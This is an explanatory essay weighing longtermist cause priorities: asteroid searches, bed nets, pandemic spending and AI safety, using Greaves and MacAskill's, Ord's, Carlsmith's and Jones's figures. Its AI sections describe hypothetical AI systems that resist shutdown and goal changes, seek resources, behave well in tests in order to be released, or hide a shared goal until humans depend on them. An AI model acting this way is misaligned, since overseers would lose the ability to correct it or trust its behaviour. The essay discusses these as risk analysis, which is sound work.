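In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It had also tracked all near-Earth asteroids at least ten kilometres wide across more than 99% of the sky. Searching makes up most of the expected cost of asteroid defence, because governments would pay for a deflection mission only if they found an asteroid on course for the Earth, which is unlikely.

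A donor today cannot pay for that search again, so the question is what it would achieve to find the large asteroids that remain. Greaves and MacAskill's figures give the following calculation:

1. The remaining chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million.
2. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, which makes the extinction risk 1 in 15 billion.
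3. They assume that early warning would let people reduce this risk by 5%, by deflecting the asteroid or by preparing bunkers and food. The reduction is then 1 in 300 billion.
4. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10¹⁹.
5. If 10²⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, $100 saves about 300,000 lives in expectation.

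They compare this with malaria nets, which they assume save one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They also assume that if the world spent $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics, it would reduce a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century by 1%.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
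| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The restricted estimate reverses the ranking, with nets saving more than 800 times as many lives per dollar as the asteroid search and slightly more than the health spending. The search matches nets at about 9 × 10¹⁶ expected future lives, so a donor has to expect hundreds of times more future lives than the restricted estimate before the search looks better. That threshold also depends on the assumptions about asteroids. If early warning reduced the extinction risk by 50% instead of 5%, the threshold would be a tenth as high.

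Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless claim that strong longtermism holds on the restricted estimate, which gives the smallest of the three futures. Among the projects that they give figures for and that donors can still fund, only AI safety work supports this claim. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness, so the claim relies on their least certain numbers.

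The table leaves out any effect nets have on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that buying nets could also be the best way to help later generations. They think this is unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the project that did the most good this century also did the most good over millions of years.

They also suggest that donors who distrust all the figures could pay for research into which long-term projects work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. To show that nobody can usefully help the far future, a critic would have to argue that no good project exists now and that nobody will ever find one. But research and saving only help if later funders act on the findings and spend the money as intended,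 and a donor cannot guarantee either.

### What is best and what people ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill state strong longtermism as two theses about the most important decisions people face today. These decisions include how a society or individual donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

Axiological strong longtermism is a thesis about value. It holds that, in these decisions:

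- every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future;
- every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits to the far future than to the near future.

Deontic strong longtermism is a thesis about duty. It holds that, in the same decisions:

- people ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future;
- people ought to choose an option that brings much larger benefits to the far future than to the near future.

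An option's "benefit" here means how much better it is than wasting the money or time, judged by what people know when they choose. An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available.

The thesis about value follows from a simpler claim, which Greaves and MacAskill call benefit ratio: the largest far-future benefit that people can achieve without net harm to the near future is many times the largest near-term benefit. Suppose that the best near-term option does 1 unit of good in the near future, while another option does 100 units in the far future and no near-term harm. The best option overall must then do at least 100 units of good. Any option within 10% of the best does at least 90, and no more than 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 89 come from the far future. (For the claim that such options are also near-best for the far future,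 the proof leaves out options that do net harm in the near term.)

None of this shows that anyone has a duty to choose those options. People may think that they have special duties to their families, or that morality allows them to put their own lives first. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add an argument from high stakes:

1. If the options differ enormously in value, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, a person ought to choose a near-best option.
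2. The most important decisions today meet all of these conditions.
3. So people ought to choose near-best options in those decisions.

If the thesis about value is true, near-best options are also near-best for the far future, and the thesis about duty follows.

The first premise still allows absolute rules, which could include that people are always free to save their own child and that torture is always wrong. It requires only that lesser freedoms give way when enough is at stake. Most people already accept this in wartime, when they may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities. They think that expected benefits alone don't override serious constraints, and that people can almost always achieve about as much without doing harm.

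Some philosophers reject the premise because they think tiny expected benefits to each of many people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton who joined the army in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, also makes only a tiny expected difference to any other individual, yet some people in these positions clearly have a duty to act. They concede that such cases may differ from choosing between near-term and far-future charities, because neither the soldier nor the voter gives up a chance to save many identified people. That concession has limited force, since donors who buy bed nets do not usually know which children would otherwise have died.

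The second premise is easiest to accept for someone who has already decided how much to give to charity. A donor with $10,000 to give makes the same financial sacrifice whether the money buys bed nets or pays for pandemic prevention. Greaves and colleagues conclude in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that efforts to help the far future are morally required, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

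How much people must give in total is a harder question, which Greaves and MacAskill do not settle. They argue that even if morality limits how much people must sacrifice, society and most people in rich countries are far below that limit. Their argument therefore supports giving more than people do now.

### How much the argument supports

Someone could accept everything so far and still think longtermism should change only a few decisions. Greaves and Tarsney call this view minimal longtermism. It holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and that doing so is extremely important for the sake of the far future. Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways.

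| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only work that directly reduces existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
| Decisions it affects | Some large public and charitable budgets, careers and technology policies | Nearly all the decisions people make |
| How far spending could rise before near-term uses became as good | Perhaps to less than 2% of world GDP | Probably to more than 50% of world GDP, for at least several decades |

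Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal view. The expansive view may be true, but they find the arguments for it much weaker and more speculative.

Finding more ways to help is difficult, as the debate over faster economic growth shows. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growth makes humanity safer by shortening the time of perils. Greaves and Tarsney answer that it might also bring advanced AI sooner, before the governments and companies that control it have better values. They are more confident that better education and forecasting would reduce existential risk, though they do not know by how much.

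If reducing existential risk turns out to be the only effective way to help the far future, "existential risk matters most" would be a more informative claim than "the far future matters most". Greaves and Tarsney worry that the broader label could lead donors to overrate hopeless projects by grouping them with valuable ones.

Longtermism seems stranger when it applies to more decisions. Hardly anyone thinks the fate of humanity should determine what they eat for breakfast, and under minimal longtermism it shouldn't. On the expansive view, though, possible effects on the far future are the main reason one option is better than another in nearly every choice.

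The two views differ most over money. The standard argument compares what a little extra spending would achieve now, when few people work on these risks, but does not show how quickly the returns would fall as spending grew. The asteroid figures suggest returns can fall very fast. If the expected number of future people is 10¹⁸, each $100 spent on Spaceguard saved 20,000 times as many expected lives as it would have if spent on nets. Because the survey found most of the dangerous asteroids, the next $100 would save only about 12 times as many as nets. Once astronomers had found the rest, further searching would achieve almost nothing.

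Other risks may absorb far more money before that happens, but a high return on the next dollar does not mean that most of the world's resources should be spent the same way. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects.

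## The view that preventing misaligned AI comes first

A donor who accepts strong longtermism still has to choose between causes, since asteroid searches, pandemic defences and AI safety work could all help people who live thousands of years from now. Many longtermists put misaligned AI first because they think it is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century, and that humans could never undo an AI takeover. They also believe that a fairly modest amount of money could lower the risk, which is the hardest part of the argument to support.

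### Ord's comparison of risks

Toby Ord published the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 6, and he judged the risk from AI to be greater than all the other risks combined.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
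| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as permanent dictatorship | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Asteroids rank much lower. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid calculation uses a figure from Ord's book, a 1 in 150 million chance of a very large impact.

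Ord started his AI estimate from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is roughly a 1 in 2 chance that within a century people will develop AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. If only such agents could cause the catastrophe, his estimate implies that building them would carry a risk of about 1 in 5.

These numbers are personal judgments, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, the risk from AI ranges from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Because these ranges overlap, the estimates do not firmly establish that AI is the greater danger. They do place AI well above nuclear war, since the lowest figure for AI is about 11 times the highest for nuclear war.

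*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone can know such risks to within a factor of three. It also points out that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" could cover several things. If he meant only AI systems that seize control, the total danger from AI is higher than 1 in 10, because people could also misuse obedient systems. If he included misuse, the chance of an AI takeover is lower. Ord thought the exact number mattered less than it might seem, and that a sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a key global priority.

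In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He gave no new numbers because the changes were small compared with the rounding in his original estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less likely. The nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was also due to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had pulled out. He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed.

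Some of the developments in AI were encouraging. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games and had no knowledge of human values. By 2024 language models had overtaken them. These models do not pursue goals by default, and they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about ethics, so the remaining problem is to make them care about right and wrong. Governments had also started to take the danger seriously. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other to release more powerful systems.

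The point about agents is less reassuring now, because companies have built agents out of language models, as Ord expected they could. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 80,000 Hours, 2025) gives the example of research tools that plan an investigation and then carry it out on the internet.

### Why advanced AI might seek power

An instrumental goal is one that is useful as a step towards something else, such as getting fuel in order to drive to another city. 80,000 Hours names three instrumental goals that would help an AI system with almost any long-term aim: avoiding being switched off, preventing changes to its goals, and gaining more resources and abilities.

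Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise the company's profits over the next 30 years. The system will earn less if someone shuts it down or gives it a different target, and it will probably earn more if it controls more money and computers. A system with the goal of doing scientific research or building the grandest possible temples would have similar reasons to avoid interference and gain resources. So people can predict that a capable system may seek power even if they don't know its ultimate goal. It could come into conflict with humans without hating them, because they want the same resources or might try to stop it.

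Greater intelligence would not necessarily give an AI system better goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win or reduce poverty instead. Carlsmith also compares a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A misaligned AI might do both, and might plan better than they do.

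This argument applies only to some systems. A system with no goals beyond its current task has little use for power that it would gain next year, and one that does not plan, or does not understand how power works, will not pursue power as a strategy. The argument also requires the system's goals to conflict with what people want. The danger therefore depends on companies building systems that plan, understand power and have long-term goals, and on their failing to control those goals.

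Developers might fail to align an AI because they cannot write goals directly into it. They train it by rewarding behaviour they can observe, and several different goals may produce the same behaviour in training. In one experiment, an AI trained on a simple racing game learned to chase a coin that had always been on its route, and it kept chasing the coin even when this lost it the race.

Carlsmith finds the popular comparison between AI's potential power over humans and humans' power over chimpanzees suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while humans can decide a great deal about how they build AI.

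### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy to turn this general worry into an argument that people could check one step at a time. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These are the "advanced planning systems" in the table.

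Carlsmith estimated each premise's probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
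| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

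The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only prevent power-seeking under the conditions a system will actually meet, and they can limit its abilities and monitor what it does. They will also have decades to improve their methods. Testing should expose many problems, unless a system behaves well in tests in order to be released.

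On the fourth premise, he expected smaller failures to give some warning, and companies have a strong incentive to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he thought the least careful developers might take the risk anyway, and that their competitors would then feel pressure to follow.

Even a trillion-dollar disaster would leave humans in charge, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought people might well recover control after such a disaster. A series of frightening AI failures might lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban, much as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents.

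This response could fail in several ways. AI might improve too quickly for governments to keep up, especially if AI systems do much of the research. Safer systems might cost more, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might cause no trouble until nobody could stop it. Fenwick and Qureshi describe a future in which companies run hundreds of millions of copies of one AI system as workers. The copies share a hidden goal, but they do their jobs well for years while businesses hand over more and more of the economy to them. By the time anyone wanted to switch them off, people might depend on them for almost everything.

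Carlsmith put little weight on the exact figure of 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small disagreements compound quickly because the probabilities are multiplied together. For example, someone who doubled the third and fifth probabilities to 80% and accepted the others would get about 21%.

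The method could also make the answer too low. People rarely call anything 99% likely, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a smaller number. They may underestimate the later premises because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. Detailed visions of the distant future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

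### The case that disaster is almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the danger is far greater. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand what they have grown. Training can make a system behave helpfully, but a system that behaves helpfully could still have any of a huge number of strange goals. Very few of those goals would be best served by keeping humans alive. A superintelligence would also win any conflict with humans, so people could not learn from their first serious failure and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree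 to stop the development of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also criticizes the method of multiplying many conditional probabilities, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Keeping Carlsmith's first two probabilities and treating the other four premises as certain raises the risk by 2070 from 5% to 52%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about whether anyone will build such systems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will get useful warnings. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to fail in ways that teach developers how to correct stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons may not carry over to a system capable enough to defeat its makers.

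A higher probability of disaster does not always make safety research a better use of money. If the risk is 5% and a research programme would cut it by one hundredth, the programme lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the risk is 90% but the problem is so hard that the same programme would cut it by only one ten-thousandth, the programme lowers the risk by 0.009 points. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have more reason to fund political efforts to stop AI development than technical research they expect to fail.

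### Why AI matters more to longtermists

Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild. One reason Ord did not rate the risk from nuclear war higher is that scientists knew of no way an all-out war with existing weapons would cause human extinction. Longtermists worry more about AI because a takeover could last as long as civilisation does. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruling AI could watch every part of society and copy itself as easily as people copy software. It would not die of old age, so people could not outlive it as they have outlived past dictators.

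An AI in control might also spread far beyond the Earth, since more resources would help it achieve almost any goal. The future could then be as long and full of activity as longtermists hope, but devoted to something worthless. How bad this would be depends on the AI's goals and on whether AI systems can have good lives. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would not be an existential catastrophe. He accepted that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but thought humans should choose that future deliberately rather than have it forced on them.

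Longtermists also hope that aligned AI would help with other dangers. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and an AI system has since predicted 200 million. Similar progress might produce better vaccines and ways of detecting new diseases. But Ord warns that faster progress in biology may create new dangers, and that language models could help more people make deadly pathogens.

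On his figures, the risks in the table other than AI add up to about 1 in 11. Even if aligned AI removed all of them, it would reduce risk by slightly less than the 1 in 10 that longtermists want to avoid by aligning it. The hope of using AI against other dangers therefore strengthens the case for AI safety work, but it also gives people a reason to build powerful AI sooner, which would leave less time to make it safe.

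### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problem

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has considered risks from AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and it gives power-seeking AI its top rating, "highest priority". According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, its current article on the topic replaced one from 2022 that made a mostly theoretical case. The new version adds evidence from experiments in which AI systems appeared to resist human control, but describes this evidence as far from definitive.

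Effective altruists rank problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The article's first four claims support the importance of preventing misaligned AI: people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, such systems may seek power, they could succeed in taking it from humans, and companies might release them without enough safeguards. The fifth is that the problem is both neglected and tractable.

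Neglectedness has changed more than scale or tractability. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on the area. An extra $1 million would have increased a $30 million budget by over 3%, but it would add only about 0.6% to the $157 million that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave to technical AI safety in 2025. If the problem is as large and as responsive to money as before, an extra dollar now does about a fifth as much good as it did then.

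Tractability is the hardest factor to judge. 80,000 Hours thinks promising research and policies could make the difference between beneficial AI and an existential catastrophe, and that there may not be much time to develop them. But while GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a malaria programme has prevented, nobody can make a similar estimate of whether a grant has prevented an AI takeover.

### What $1 billion could achieve

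GiveWell's estimates for its 2025 grants work out at roughly $5,000 per life saved. At that price, another $1 billion would save 200,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI, combined with their lowest figure for the number of future people, give a very different result:

1. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or worse, in the next century. They consider this highly conservative, since expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%.
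2. They assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
3. The spending therefore reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1%, which is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
4. If 10¹⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, a 1 in 100,000 reduction saves one billion lives in expectation.

On these assumptions, spending the money on AI saves 5,000 times as many lives as spending it on global health. To find the smallest reduction in risk that would make the two equally good, a donor can divide the lives saved now by the expected number of future lives:

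break-even reduction in risk = 200,000 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 500 million

Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates of the future lower this threshold much further.

| Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by $1 billion of AI work | Reduction in risk needed to match global health |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion | 1 in 5 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 5 quintillion |

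Reducing the risk from AI is also far more cost-effective than the other longtermist projects for which Greaves and MacAskill give figures. If 10¹⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, $100 saves the equivalent of 100 lives through AI work, but only 0.02 through stronger health systems that prevent pandemics. This 5,000-fold difference comes more from the assumed costs than from the assumed risks. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that it takes $1 billion to remove 1% of the risk from AI and $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from pandemics, while the assumed risk from AI is only about 22 times as high.

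The two costs are for different kinds of spending. The AI money goes to carefully chosen projects, while the pandemic money pays for general improvements to health systems around the world. If $1 billion of equally well-targeted work could remove 1% of the pandemic risk, AI work would be only 22 times as cost-effective. With Ord's risk estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics, it would be only three times as cost-effective. A longtermist who knows of an unusually good pandemic project could reasonably fund that first.

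### The numbers that decide the result

The comparison with global health depends less on an enormous future than critics sometimes suppose. If spending $1 billion on AI work really reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, it saves as many lives as spending the same amount on malaria programmes, provided the expected number of future people is 20 billion. At ten billion lives per century, humanity would need to survive for only another 200 years to reach that number.

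The conclusion would also hold if the risk were much lower than Greaves and MacAskill assume. With their other figures unchanged, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 million before the two uses of the money did equal good. Alternatively, the share of catastrophes that the money prevents would have to fall from 1% to 0.0002%.

An error in one number would have to be very large to change the ranking, but smaller errors in several numbers could combine to change it. If the risk, the share prevented and the number of future people were each about 17 times too high, the advantage would disappear. The calculation also gives each future life the same weight as a present one and assumes that preventing an AI catastrophe would give humanity the long future used in the estimate.

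The weakest input is the 1%. Researchers can at least argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe from what they know about training and how current systems behave, but Greaves and MacAskill had no hard data on how much of that risk money can remove. Even on their figures, the billion dollars has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The money could also increase the risk, for example if safety research helped companies to build powerful systems sooner. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls from a billion lives to 200 million, which is still 1,000 times that of global health spending. If the chances are reversed, the programme has an expected loss of 200 million lives. A donor who cannot tell which is more likely does not know whether the programme is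 among the best or the worst uses of the money.

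## The view that AI risk is urgent for people alive today

In their case for AI safety work, Greaves and MacAskill count at least 10¹⁴ future lives. Some effective altruists think this makes the case needlessly hard to accept. If misaligned AI were to kill everyone within the next 20 or 30 years, most of the people it killed would be people who are already alive. Someone can want to prevent that without having any opinion about the far future.

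### Leaving out the distant future

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested that effective altruists replace their usual introduction to moral philosophy with "Holy shit, x-risk", where "x-risk" means existential risk. He thinks newcomers will accept only a few strange ideas, so advocates should start with the claim that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. He expects people who believe that claim to mostly agree on what to do, whatever they think about future generations.

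The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that happens on this timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. He also thought that emphasising the risk to people alive today would lead sceptics to argue about whether the danger is real, which he considered more important than whether anyone can predict the distant future.

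In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) compared AI risk to a hypothetical new malaria parasite, discovered during research on bed nets, that was likely to wipe out humanity within decades. The researchers would need to convince people that the parasite existed, but not that stopping it was worthwhile.

However, reducing a serious danger isn't always the best use of the next dollar. The forecaster Eli Lifland examined arguments that AI risk is urgent for people alive today and concluded that it becomes the top priority only if future people count. Whether he is right depends largely on how much a donation reduces the risk.

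### The calculation for people alive today

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so AI safety work saves as many of them if it reduces the chance of everyone's death by

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 41,000

A longtermist who expects 10¹⁴ future lives needs a risk reduction of only 1 in 500 million. The required reduction is about 12,000 times larger if only people alive today count, but AI work may still achieve it. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's disputed assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes.

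| Chance that AI kills everyone alive today | Reduction from $1 billion | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $122 |

Bed nets are the better option at the lowest risk, which Greaves and MacAskill used for their conservative estimate. AI work is better once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is far higher, but it covers a whole century and includes takeovers that people might survive. People alive today benefit only from preventing a catastrophe that would happen during their lifetimes.

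Alexander did a similar calculation. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which charities like those GiveWell recommends could save for $30 million. He guessed that spending $30 million on existential risk could achieve much better than a one-in-a-million chance, but he had no measurements to support the guess.

Counting years of life makes the test harder for AI spending to pass, because malaria programmes mostly save young children. Suppose each child gains 60 years, while the average person alive today has 40 left. The malaria money then saves 12 million years of life. If everyone died, 328 billion years would be lost, so the AI money has to reduce the risk by about 0.0037 percentage points to match. If the catastrophe were 20 years away, the average person would lose only about 20 years, and the threshold would rise to around 0.007 percentage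 points.

If AI eventually improved medicine enough for everyone to live for centuries, a child saved from malaria would probably gain those centuries too. The threshold would then return to roughly the figure for lives.

Yglesias answered Lifland by questioning whether most people need a single top priority. He thought AI risk was important but had little new to write about it, so he wrote more columns about pandemics and gave 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund. He had also never seen anyone claim to need another $75 million to carry out a plan that would probably prevent extinction. This is a reasonable answer for a columnist, whose extra effort on AI would achieve little, but a foundation that can fund either bed nets or AI research still has to choose between them.

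### What governments should pay

Governments of rich countries face an easier test because they will pay millions of dollars to save one of their citizens. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the United States' ordinary cost-benefit rules to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a disaster in the next decade at about 1%, or ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They then calculate what it would be worth to reduce the danger:

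1. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion would reduce the chance of such a disaster this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, so those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
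5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package is therefore worth buying even if future generations count for nothing. The least certain number is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgment instead of data. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a disaster in at least one of them. Below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the cost. But the other assumptions are deliberately cautious. If the calculation counted all Americans and used the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the package would pay for itself at about 0.025 points.

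This argument does not put AI first. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest of the package would go towards preventing pandemics. The argument also does not show that a donor should prefer the package to bed nets. Reducing the probability of a disaster that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide in expectation. Each life would cost $80,000 on average, 16 times as much as saving a life through GiveWell, though the best measures in the package may cost much less than that average.

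Shulman and Thornley think longtermism is a poor guide for governments because it would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. Voters would reject a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, since it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

Longtermism still has a use in their account. Refuges that help a few survivors rebuild civilisation would save hardly any of today's population, so an ordinary cost-benefit test gives little reason to build them. If longtermists persuaded Americans to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may also be willing to campaign for protection that benefits everyone but few people have a selfish reason to work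 for.

Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, because the best measures pass both tests and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of starting and, if it starts, a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but only 0.25 if early detection had already halved the second. The example shows why returns fall, but not how much risk would remain.

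### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

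In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing AI risk for ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. People should keep increasing their spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. At that point,

safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × remaining risk × value of life

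Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a responsiveness of only 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the answer is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's main case is more optimistic about what money can do. He assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

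| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

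Jones also ran ten million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best choice is to spend nothing if a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk.

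One per cent of American GDP is around $280 billion, compared with the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in 2025. If safety work is even moderately effective, the gap suggests that governments spend too little on it. But Jones chose the figures for effectiveness himself, and nobody knows whether researchers could use hundreds of billions of dollars well.

### Why people alive today might want AI sooner

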